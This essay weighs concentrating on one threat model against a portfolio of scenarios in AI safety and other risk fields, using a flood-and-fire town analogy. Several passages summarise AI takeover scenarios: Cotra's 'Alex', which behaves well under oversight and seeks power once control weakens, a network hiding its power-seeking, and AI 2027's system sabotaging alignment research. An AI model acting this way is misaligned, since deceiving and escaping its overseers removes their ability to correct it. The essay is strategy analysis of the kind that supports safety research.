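# Planning around one threat model or several in the study of advanced technology

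## What a threat model is and how it steers a field

People who study the dangers of an advanced technology often have to start work before the harm they fear has ever happened. A road-safety office can count last year's crashes and spend its money where they happened. Pandemic planners, reactor engineers, astronomers who track asteroids and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have far fewer records, or none, so they plan from accounts of how a disaster might come about. There are usually more such accounts than people to work on them. Each field therefore has to divide its effort between the danger it fears most and the others, and it does so even if nobody discusses how.

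A *threat model* is an account of the starting conditions and steps that would lead to a particular harm, and the points where someone could stop it. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write down what an attacker wants and can do before they decide what to defend. A *scenario* is one possible course of events that planners consider without predicting it will happen. Climate science relies heavily on scenarios, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2023) calls plausible descriptions of how the future may develop, "neither predictions nor forecasts".

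The council of an imaginary town fears that several days of rain upstream will lift the river over the embankment at the low bend and flood the old quarter. This is a threat model because it has a beginning (wet ground and heavy rain), a sequence of steps, and places to intervene (a reservoir in the upper valley, a higher embankment, an early evacuation). A scenario is more specific, such as "Ninety millimetres of rain fall over two days in March and the bank gives way at night." Dozens of scenarios fit the same threat model.

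Disaster specialists break risk into parts. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, a *hazard* is the event or process that may cause damage, *exposure* is the people and property in its way, and *vulnerability* is whatever makes them suffer more from it. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* treats disaster risk as a function of all three. In the town, the flood is the hazard and the houses in the old quarter are the exposure. The vulnerability includes a single road out, a clinic with its generator in the basement, and many old people who live alone. Threat models tend to start from the hazard, but a vulnerability such as the single road would do as much harm in a fire as in a flood.

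PreventionWeb also separates deterministic risk modelling, which estimates the impact of a single scenario, from probabilistic modelling, which covers all possible scenarios and their likelihoods. Probabilistic models of floods can use decades of river records. For a technology that nobody has finished building, both the list of scenarios and their likelihoods are guesswork.

### Threat models in AI

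Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a useful way to take an AI threat model apart. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides it into a *development model*, which explains how the technology arises, and a *risk model*, which explains how the technology then does harm. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them. The harm Shah has in mind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.)

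A threat model with one half missing leaves a predictable question unanswered. The "utility maximiser", an imagined AI system that always picks the action that best serves a fixed goal, has a detailed risk model. Such a system would seek power, resources and its own survival, since these help with almost any goal. Researchers can therefore propose remedies, such as systems that pursue their goals only mildly or that learn the goal from human behaviour. But Shah had no account of how anyone would come to build a utility maximiser, so his slide has a drawing of a shrug in place of a likelihood. Deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and reward) and language models both seemed to him plausible routes to powerful AI, but neither came with a risk model, so the shrug appears in place of remedies.

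Shah's own candidate threat model covers both halves. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for example because of a pandemic. The system uses its general reasoning to adapt and continues to have large effects, but it no longer does what people want. Researchers can derive remedies from the steps of this story. They can inspect the network to check that it learned the right concept, search for situations in which it goes wrong, and have it fall back on a safe default when conditions look unfamiliar. Shah still thought that the field lacked compelling examples of either kind of model.

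The two halves also constrain each other. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, Shah argued that developers run reinforcement learning on tasks of a week at most, so one would expect a model to seek short-term reward and be less likely to develop the long-term ambitions needed for a bid for power. This claim about harm depends on how models are trained, so it weakens if developers lengthen the tasks.

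AI researchers also sort harms by their source. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe two established categories and add a third. *Misuse* is harm from people who use an AI system unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. An *accident* is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. *Structural risk* is harm that arises from incentives and institutions, with no single careless or malicious actor to blame. They illustrate structural risk with a prominent but disputed reading of the First World War, in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On this reading, the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. They suggest that when studying an avalanche, it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

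These categories overlap. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Whittlestone and a co-author would call the crash both an accident and a result of the incentives, since *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The terms also have different implications for blame. In a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Shah observed that people do blame Boeing for its 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests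 that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

More recently, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divided risks into four areas in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They keep misuse and structural risk but split accidents into misalignment, where the AI system in some broad sense "knows" that it is acting against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does not. They acknowledge that the areas overlap and leave gaps. They drew the lines where the remedies differ, which suggests that threat models are meant to help people choose remedies.

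### From a threat model to a research programme

Suppose the town council adopts the river model. It buys gauges for the upper valley and relies on their readings for warnings. It has no procedure for recording brown hillsides in August, so it doesn't treat them as a warning of fire. The council hires a hydrologist, who sits on the panel when a second post opens, and the town gets an engineer who knows embankments. The council promptly considers a proposal to raise the bank by half a metre, but a proposal to clear scrub from the ridge seems unrelated to the town's safety. At the end of the year the council reports improvements in centimetres of embankment and hours of flood notice, neither of which measures the risk of fire.

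All of this work is sensible, and it will save lives if the river floods. But it leaves the town about as vulnerable to a fire on the ridge as it was ten years earlier, even though every indicator the town publishes has improved.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw the same pattern in AI policy. People who worried about misuse looked to biotechnology for lessons, as another field whose discoveries can be used for good or harm, and they discussed reviewing papers before publication and keeping powerful systems from unethical users. People who worried about accidents turned to machine-learning engineers and worked on making systems easier to interpret and less brittle. Hardly anyone consulted the historians and social scientists who study how bad outcomes arise without anybody wanting them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both groups focused mainly on the last step before the harm, so most of their remedies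 addressed that step.

Inside a company, this sequence can be formal. Under the approach that Shah and colleagues set out for Google DeepMind, staff describe realistic ways a hostile user could do severe harm with an AI system. They identify the capabilities this user would need, write tests for them, and set a score above which misuse becomes possible. They use forecasts of when a model will reach that score to decide how soon protections must be ready. A model that scores below the threshold needs no extra protection against that misuse. The approach also calls for testers who work separately from the people building the protections, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. This probably helps most with finding flaws in the protections. If nobody described a route to harm at the outset, there is no test for it, so the scores won't reveal the danger.

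People want this narrowing. A town with no threat model would buy some sandbags, a fire hose and a siren, and would not be well prepared for any disaster. The announcement of Shah's talk *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021) describes it as notoriously hard to know what to work on in AI alignment and presents threat models as a way to help. According to the announcement, once researchers have a good story of how the catastrophe would happen, they can judge a piece of work by how much less likely it makes that story. *Threat Model Literature Review* surveys such stories and assesses their strengths and weaknesses by how well they help researchers generate and rank projects.

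### How one model comes to dominate

A *dominant threat model* is the one that receives most of a field's effort and shapes what the field counts as relevant work. A threat model can become dominant without anyone deciding that it should. The scholar Lynn Eden traced one such case in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). For more than half a century, American nuclear war planners calculated blast damage but left out fire damage, although fire had done massive damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

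Shortly after the Second World War, analysts made a technical judgement that they could calculate blast but not predict fire, which depended on too many variables, such as the weather. The agencies built up knowledge and routines for blast, and these routines shaped how later planners understood the problem. Eden calls the result an organisational frame. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, quotes her as saying that such a frame covers "what counts as problems", and it also covers the limits on acceptable solutions. *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) adds that an organisation's history and goals determine whom it recruits, so hiring also perpetuates the frame. The physicists Theodore Postol and Harold Brode argued that fire from larger weapons near cities would usually reach further than blast, and that planners could predict it about as well, but the Pentagon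 decided in 1992 not to reconsider the matter.

Hughes suspected that the planners had another motive for leaving out fire, that it was too horrible to contemplate or too repugnant to put before the public. Eden had looked for both motives and concluded that neither mattered much. She also found no close political direction of the damage calculations; presidential directives left the military a great deal of room. She concedes one weakness in her account. A separate research community disputed the physics, and she chose a side. If Postol and Brode were wrong, the planners had a better excuse than she allows, but leaving out a quantity because it is hard to compute still has the same effect as setting it to zero.

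Few fields are as secretive or hierarchical as war planning, but similar forces affect them. A threat model described early and vividly has an advantage. In AI, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others described the utility maximiser early and in detail. Later writers have had to respond to it, so even its critics help keep it central. Writing a rival account is slow and thankless, because any detailed account of the future contains errors that some specialist will spot. Funding strengthens the early account's advantage. Eden describes government-funded researchers whose work both followed and shaped government priorities. A funder who takes advice from researchers it already supports is likely to hear that their problem is the important one.

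Threat models also shape a field's vocabulary. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) remarked that his fellow speakers disagreed about a great deal, including whether AI risk comes in three types or four, but all accepted misuse and misalignment as two of the types. He proposed dropping this distinction, which they took for granted even though nobody had imposed it.

The pressure for a simple message comes from outside the field as well as from within, partly because an executive with half an hour for the subject will probably remember only one threat model. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes her job in AI safety at Google DeepMind as partly thinking deeply about strategy and partly talking a lot, often to senior executives, about what the threat models are.

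The economist Thomas Schelling explained this pressure, and the harm it can do, in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of how Japan surprised the United States in December 1941. In the passages that SKMurphy (2018) reprints, Schelling writes that the American government was alert but expected the wrong attack, because planners were so busy with the "obvious" Japanese moves that they did not hedge against the move Japan made. He describes the error as a loop in which a contingency that nobody has studied looks strange, therefore seems improbable, and therefore goes unstudied. His fear for the future was "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely".

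Schelling attributed this to the demands of governing rather than to stupidity. Diplomacy with allies, bargaining among the armed services, budget hearings and public debate all seem to require a few vivid, oversimplified dangers. Planners ought to think in finer terms and allow for a wide range of contingencies, but the planners who matter are very busy and must also take part in the hearings and the bargaining. He called this "the genuine dilemma of government". It is one case, and everybody who reads about it knows how it ended, a difficulty that Wohlstetter's own analysis of signals and noise addresses. Still, Schelling's explanation makes the usual advice to "consider more possibilities" look rather facile, since officials lack the time and attention to follow it.

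### Who is choosing

Arguments about whether to plan around one threat model or several go wrong when people don't distinguish between what one researcher, one organisation and a whole field should do.

A researcher has one career and a particular training, and the value of her work depends partly on what others are already doing. She may be right to spend her career on river embankments even in a town that neglects fire, because somebody has to know embankments thoroughly and her choice does not commit the town to anything.

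An organisation has to ask what it can change. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because these often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer has little power to provide. They also leave out mistakes, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to keep severe ones rare. These omissions seem defensible for one company. But if every other organisation adopted the same plan for the same reasons, nobody would be working on structural risk, even though no single organisation had made an error.

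Mostly, nobody is in charge of a field. Its division of effort results from the separate choices of researchers, employers and funders, and advice that is sound for each of them can produce a bad division overall. Suppose a thousand people each reason, correctly, that the next hour of work should go to the most likely disaster. If none of them considers what the other 999 are doing, the field ends up with a single threat model that no one chose for it. How far they should spread out depends on how quickly extra work on the same problem becomes less useful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe addressed their call for historians and social scientists to join the discussion of AI to the field as a whole, so an engineer who read it and kept doing engineering had not ignored their advice.

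People take three main positions on how the field as a whole should direct its effort. Some would put most of it into the threat model that looks worst. Others would hold a *portfolio*, a deliberate division of effort over several scenarios or assumptions, in case the most favoured one is wrong. A third group would start from vulnerability and repair the weaknesses that make many different disasters worse, which in the town would mean building a second road out.

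## The case for concentrating on one threat model

A person can want most of a field's effort to go to one threat model and still believe the other dangers are real. The town's engineer may accept that the ridge will burn one day and still want every spare pound spent on flood defences, because she thinks a flood would kill far more people.

### How much is at stake

Her argument is about expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. If one scenario accounts for most of the expected loss, it should get most of the effort.

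The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument on a very large scale in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that each could support 10¹⁰ people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

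Bostrom argued from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades, so whether settlement happens matters far more than when. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He concluded that a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

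Maxipok supports concentrating on one threat model only if that threat carries most of the risk and work on it would make a difference, because engineered pandemics, AI and a permanent world dictatorship could all be existential catastrophes. The argument also relies on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom considered the case where only present people count and none of them will live to see the stars settled. Sudden extinction would then take about forty years of life from each of some six billion people, a loss he put in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease.

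Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a case that doesn't depend on the distant future. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that *superintelligence*, an AI system with cognitive abilities far beyond those of humans, would kill everyone if it were built with anything like present methods. They want an international ban on building it.

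If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, much other AI work would be pointless, including efforts to keep it away from terrorists or to make sure that a democracy builds it first. Yudkowsky has used the label "AI notkilleveryoneism" to distinguish extinction from the many other problems discussed as AI safety. How much of this argument a reader should accept depends heavily on the probability of extinction. Someone who puts it at five per cent can agree that extinction is the worst danger and still find plenty of value in the other work.

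The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise maxipok from a position closer to Bostrom's, since they too think the far future matters enormously. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but it would also lock in a degree of authoritarian control that makes all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Anyone who follows maxipok has to choose the world government.

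To show what goes wrong, they split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. A subscript 0 marks the result of doing nothing in particular, and a subscript 1 marks the result of the action. The gain from the action is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

MacAskill and Assadi call the term before the plus sign the action's existential impact and the term after it its trajectory impact. If K₀ is 100, the world government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Together, these make the future 4 points worse, but a follower of maxipok misses this because the rule leaves out trajectory impact.

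Leaving it out would be harmless if almost every future were either nearly worthless or very good, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Some people defend this assumption by saying that any decent civilisation will eventually work out what is good and do it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might arrange never to learn it. Others say that the best use of resources could be a thousand times better than ordinary uses, so any future without it is worth very little by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about that claim. Even if it is true, different groups may end up holding different shares of the universe, and if 40 per cent of the resources go to the best use, the future has roughly 40 per cent of its possible value.

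They also reject the idea that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. An AI system that can copy itself and check the copies against backups could enforce a constitution indefinitely. They think this kind of lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century.

Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, defended Bostrom. One pointed out that he offered a rule of thumb, and that finding a case where it fails does not supply a better one. Another proposed a weaker Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would destroy more than nine tenths of those futures' value and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. The United States, China and Russia are also much more likely to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to make permanent.

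This is a fair defence of maxipok as a first approximation. MacAskill and Assadi's example uses invented numbers, so it shows that the rule can fail but not how often. But the weaker Dichotomy is also a guess, and it doesn't remove the need to work out trajectory impact when a proposal has obvious political drawbacks.

A comment under Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, another summary of the same paper, raises a more practical difficulty. Even if we knew that AI carried most of the existential risk, we still wouldn't know whether to slow its development or press ahead. Slowing down might reduce the risk, but pressing ahead might too, if careful developers need to solve alignment before careless ones build something dangerous.

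### Working backward from one danger

Researchers can choose between remedies by working backward from the harm through a detailed threat model and asking what would have prevented each step.

DeepMind's 2022 *Threat Model Literature Review* compared published accounts of AI catastrophe and showed how much their detail matters. In one of them, Joe Carlsmith split the danger into six claims and multiplied their probabilities to reach about 5 per cent for a catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers found this useful for locating disagreements, but his account lacked a development model, which they thought made it hard to come up with concrete research questions.

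Ajeya Cotra's account gave researchers more to work with. In her story, a company trains a model called Alex on many kinds of task and rewards it when human evaluators approve. Alex becomes a capable planner. It also learns that it is being trained and what its evaluators look for, so it behaves well as long as humans are in control and seeks power when that control weakens. Several research projects follow from this story. Since Alex can earn approval by impressing its evaluators, developers might supervise how it reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. Since its motives may differ from its behaviour, researchers might look inside the network and select for better motives. The story also points to a risk in existing practice, because developers who use human feedback to remove every visible fault may only have taught the model what evaluators can see.

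The DeepMind team also wrote a consensus threat model, in a companion post that Vika (2022) lists in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. In this scenario, developers scale up neural networks and fine-tune them with human feedback. Either the training rewards behaviour that nobody wanted, or the network learns a goal that matches its developers' wishes in training but not elsewhere. The network then seeks power and hides that it is doing so. This was the team's view in 2022, and it gave them one scenario to judge their projects against.

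*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is more recent and much more detailed. In its scenario, an American company comes close to automating programming early in 2027, and China steals its model. The company's AI speeds up research on its own successors and reaches superintelligence in about a year. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months and narrowly succeed.

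In episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), Eli Lifland explained the reasons for writing a concrete story about AI takeover. Many people said there might be some kind of takeover, but he thought they hadn't worked out what it would look like. A concrete story gives critics something definite to dispute and helps those who agree with it decide what to work on first. It also holds the attention of people who would not finish an abstract argument.

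The authors also learned from the writing itself. They tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. They could easily have missed this difficulty if they had written only that governments would slow down when necessary.

Each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely to be right. A story with ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, has about an 11 per cent chance of being right on all ten. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals the AI has in AI 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for such AI beyond 2027 by the time the group published the scenario.

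Choosing the likeliest event at every step doesn't solve the problem, as Lifland noted. Suppose each month has a 3 per cent chance of some wild event. A writer who always picks the likelier course will describe two years without one, though the chance of at least one in that time is about 52 per cent. The story would seem sober, but it would be calmer than the world usually is.

Lifland and his colleagues can answer that most remedies would help even if only part of the story came true. A company that protects its models better after reading about the theft will also be safer from other thieves in other years. The team doesn't claim much certainty about the later chapters, either. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes more than thirty runs of a four-hour exercise in which eight to fourteen people play out the story from April 2027. The team considered that the last point at which the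 story was close to a robust prediction. From that starting point, some groups reach a superintelligence that follows human intentions, others reach a misaligned one, and a few end in a world war.

Kokotajlo's earlier forecast is some evidence for the method. In 2021 he published a single scenario for the years to 2026, and in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) Scott Alexander judged that it could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he also rewrote the text of *AI 2027*. Nor can we infer how often such scenarios succeed from one success by a forecaster who became known for it.

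More importantly, these arguments support studying scenarios in detail, which is compatible with studying several. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, and Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that his group hoped to inspire many other people to write their own. The arguments favor a single threat model only if the field lacks the resources to study more than one in detail.

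### Critical mass

A small field sometimes can't develop many scenarios in detail. Work on what became *AI 2027* began more than a year before publication, and three people eventually worked on it full time. Hundreds of others reviewed the text. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that very few people think about superintelligence through concrete stories. If they had split up across thirty scenarios, they might have produced thirty sketches, none detailed enough for anyone to learn from its errors.

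People who work on the same problem can also build on each other's results. The DeepMind reviewers counted it in favour of Carlsmith's account that other researchers had formalised parts of it and proved results about when the best way to pursue a goal involves seeking power. They also saw that Cotra's account might make a similar one by Richard Ngo redundant. Checking proofs and spotting redundant accounts requires several people who know the same subject well and use its terms in the same way, so it could not happen if thirty researchers each worked alone on a different problem.

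But a large group can share a mistake as easily as a concept. American war planners left fire out of their damage calculations even though they had many colleagues and decades of accumulated work on blast. Advocates of concentration can reply that a well-known account also attracts critics, and that a field can pay for criticism. The AI Futures Project, for example, offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast. Such payments help improve an account, but they probably do less to attract people who think it is about the wrong danger.

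The argument from critical mass is strongest for a small field. If a field has only twenty researchers, they may all need to work on the same threat model to make progress. A field of two thousand could staff several groups of useful size, so it would need some other reason to add the last few hundred researchers to the largest group.

### Whether the hardest case covers the easier ones

Computer security engineers often plan for the strongest attacker they can imagine, because a defence that stops that attacker should also stop weaker ones. Some alignment researchers apply similar reasoning to an AI system that is far more capable than its overseers and hides its aims. If they could make that system safe, they could presumably use the same methods on less capable systems that don't hide their aims, so the field would not need to solve each case separately.

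Preparing for the worst threat works when the dangers differ in degree and the same remedy applies to all of them. An embankment built for the worst flood in two centuries will hold back an ordinary one, and a test that catches a skilful liar will probably catch a clumsy one. But the embankment offers no protection against fire. Similarly, an AI system that faithfully does what its user wants would help a user who wants to make a bioweapon. Stopping that user takes security and restrictions on access, which researchers would not develop by studying how to make the system obedient.

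The advice also conflicts with the advice to be concrete. The DeepMind reviewers listed as a strength that Carlsmith's account encompasses many other threat models, but added that this could also be a weakness, because specificity is important. A danger described broadly enough to cover all the others may be too vague to suggest an experiment.

The argument for working on the hard case is that success on easy cases may not carry over to it. In Cotra's story, for example, developers could correct every fault they see in present systems and become overconfident about later ones. A solution to the hard version of a problem will more often work on an easy version than the reverse. This seems right to both methodical planners and optimists when researchers must choose one version of the same problem, provided that the hard version has a solution.

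The hardest version of the alignment problem may have no solution in the time available. *AI 2027* tried and failed to give a believable ending to a world in which alignment needs a long slowdown. A researcher could conclude that extra effort matters most in the middling cases, where a few months of caution would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude instead that nobody should build superintelligence. Their ban would also cover some easier cases, because nobody could misuse a superintelligence that was never built, but it wouldn't help with harm from the weaker systems already in use.

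### What can wait

The remaining argument is that a field should first deal with the danger that would end everything, because people who survive can return to the other problems later, with more knowledge and money. In AI, those who make this argument expect superintelligence to be a much greater help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a common view, citing Yudkowsky among others, that outcomes are "all or nothing": either people fail to align superintelligence and lose control of the future for good, or they succeed and use it to solve everything else. On this view, time spent today on the legal rights of digital minds is taken from alignment and goes to a question that a superintelligence could answer better.

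MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait, but they think several cannot, some because they will arrive before aligned superintelligence does. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress, including new weapons, into a decade, while human thought and official procedure continue at their usual pace. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

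Other problems come later but have to be solved early. An agreement to share power after advanced AI arrives is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will be ahead, because each party might end up needing it. Once a country or company has a clear lead, it has much less reason to sign. Institutions also take time to change. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it had to give fifteen days' public notice. Someone would have to shorten such procedures before an emergency. Early work can also affect who gets superintelligent help and how soon, and it makes little sense to leave that question to the superintelligence.

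People who would defer the other problems can reply that all these preparations are wasted if alignment fails. MacAskill and Assadi's formula makes this precise by multiplying any improvement in the surviving futures by P₁, the probability of reaching such a future. The improvement keeps nine tenths of its value if that probability is 0.9, but only a twentieth if it is 0.05, as a pessimist might say. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a reason, which more hopeful people lack, to put off the other problems. They could agree with those people about every deadline that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe and still divide their time differently.

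Deferring a decision can take work. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties on digital rights and space resources should need explicit reauthorisation, and that governments should temporarily ban the settlement of space. Without such measures, whoever acts first may decide questions that everyone else meant to leave for later.

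## The case for a portfolio of scenarios

Anyone who wants to postpone work on other problems must be fairly sure which one is most urgent, and supporters of a portfolio lack that confidence. Many of them agree that superintelligence could be the worst danger from AI, but they think serious harm could come about in enough other ways that a field should keep people working on several of them.

### Three perspectives on AI

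Dafoe (2020) set out this view in *AI Governance* for readers concerned mainly with the long-term future. He granted that superintelligent AI could threaten human survival more than any other danger, but he treated superintelligence as only one of three perspectives on what advanced AI might be like.

The superintelligence perspective focuses on the danger from one or a few superintelligent agents. Dafoe thought this perspective most useful for scenarios in which AI improves very quickly, for instance by improving itself.

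He also asked readers to imagine an *ecology* of AI systems, in which many different systems share the world with people. Some would behave like agents and others more like services or corporations. In Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, for example, machine minds displace humans from the economy and compete until they live at subsistence level, but no superintelligence takes over. Eric Drexler expected many AI services, each superhuman at a narrow task, and thought these would be easier to build safely than a single general agent.

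The remaining perspective treats AI as a *general purpose technology*, like steam power or electricity. Even ordinary AI could lower the share of income that goes to workers, make surveillance cheaper or shift military power from one country to another. Dafoe considered this the closest of the three to how most economists and policy analysts think.

Dafoe's central claim is that superintelligence is sufficient for existential risk but not necessary, just as a flood is enough to ruin a town's old quarter but a fire could ruin it too. This alone doesn't refute the case for concentrating on superintelligence, because the other routes might account for only a hundredth of the risk. Dafoe also needs them to account for a good deal of it, and for that he relies on examples and on how uncertain everyone is.

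Each perspective implies different work. If the danger is a superintelligence that arrives soon and suddenly, it makes sense to help the few groups most likely to build one develop good safety expertise and a careful culture. If the danger is spread over many scenarios, the chances to reduce it are spread over them too, and the field needs economists, social scientists and people who know how policy gets made. The perspectives are compatible, because even someone who worries only about superintelligence has to know what sort of economy and international politics it would emerge into.

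### A route through nuclear deterrence

In one of Dafoe's examples, fairly mundane improvements in sensors and cyberweapons could make nuclear war more likely. He lists the technologies but leaves out most of the steps in between, which follow from ordinary deterrence theory.

Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, so countries hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. If AI becomes much better at finding launchers in satellite images and submarines in undersea sensor data, an opponent might hope to destroy nearly all the hidden weapons at once. Cyberweapons could make matters worse by threatening the communications a government needs to retaliate. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to use them early in a crisis, or to let automated systems respond faster than people can. If both sides automate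 their responses, their systems could react to each other and escalate before any official understands what started the fighting, which Dafoe calls "flash" escalation.

No AI system in this story is superintelligent or misaligned. The image classifier finds launchers, as its makers intended, and an alignment researcher who inspected it would have nothing to fix. The people best placed to notice the danger know about submarines and command systems, and a field devoted to superintelligence would have little reason to hire them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar route through missile defence. A country with a highly effective shield could attack without fear of retaliation, so a rival may feel pressure to strike before the shield is finished.

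A sceptic can find some support in Dafoe's own footnotes, which cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years: 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. If better sensors tripled the nuclear risk, they would add 2 in 1,000, which a field could offset by cutting the risk from unaligned AI by a fiftieth.

Dafoe answers that many of these dangers matter as *risk factors*, Ord's term for things that raise existential risk indirectly. He compares them to smoking, since a policy that reduces smoking may prevent more cancer deaths than the same money spent on chemotherapy. A confrontation between nuclear powers would make them less able to cooperate on anything, including AI. If it made a catastrophe from unaligned AI even a tenth more likely, it would add 10 in 1,000 to existential risk on Ord's figures, five times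 the direct effect. All these numbers are guesses, but someone who accepts Ord's estimates should probably study nuclear deterrence mainly for its effect on other risks.

Another of Dafoe's indirect routes is competition. In a race to build advanced AI, developers cut corners on safety because safety reduces performance. The same pressure applies to anything else that reduces performance, such as privacy or equality, and people might eventually lose much of what they value to competition without anyone choosing to. Because the dangers are so varied, Dafoe concluded that the field needs "a broad and diverse portfolio". He wanted it to be closely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking rather than isolated from them.

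### Spreading over assumptions

An older kind of portfolio covers different guesses about the technology. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that because nobody knew how advanced AI systems would work, research teams should start from different assumptions. Researchers who expect future systems to resemble present ones will experiment on current systems, for instance to study how they exploit flaws in their reward, while those who expect something quite different will try to derive safety properties from first principles. Teams could also differ over whether to define a goal explicitly or have the system learn it from people, and whether to build one unified agent or many separately trained parts that check each other.

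Krakovna valued research that covered reasonable assumptions others were neglecting. She called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research somewhat controversial, but thought it quite useful because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. For the same reason, she wanted more people to work on modular systems and less popular algorithms.

Research based on an unlikely assumption can deserve funding. Suppose, for example, that exactly one of three assumptions is true, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and that one team is enough to solve the problem if its assumption is right. If three teams all choose the most likely assumption, they have a 60 per cent chance of success. If each team chooses a different assumption, one is certain to succeed, although the other two will have wasted their time. The team with the 10 per cent assumption will probably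 fail, but it adds ten percentage points to the overall chance of success. If one team isn't enough to solve the problem, the advantage of splitting up shrinks and may disappear.

This is different from spreading effort over harms. Krakovna's teams are all trying to make advanced AI safe, and the field does well if one of them has the right assumptions. Dafoe's dangers can occur together, so success against one doesn't make up for neglecting another. In the town, Krakovna's method would have one engineer assume the river will come over the embankment and another assume it will seep underneath. They would make a better flood team, but no one would be working on the fire on the ridge.

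Krakovna's post is dated, since its examples are mostly reinforcement-learning agents and it doesn't discuss language models. One approach she mentioned, learning from human feedback, had taught an AI system to do a backflip. Developers later used the same approach to train language models, so work done with one kind of system in mind turned out to be useful for another.

### A longer list of harms

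More recent portfolios cover many more harms than Dafoe's examples. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the "grand challenges" that very rapid technological progress would bring: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, the lock-in of values, digital minds, the governance of space, new competitive pressures and damage to people's ability to reason together. They also include abundance, because society could fail to share the benefits of AI, and challenges that nobody has thought of yet.

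Concentration of power shows why researchers who plan around several threat models don't treat every threat as a problem of misalignment. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials, who can desert him. An army of obedient drones would remove that check, and it would be more dangerous the more reliably it followed his orders.

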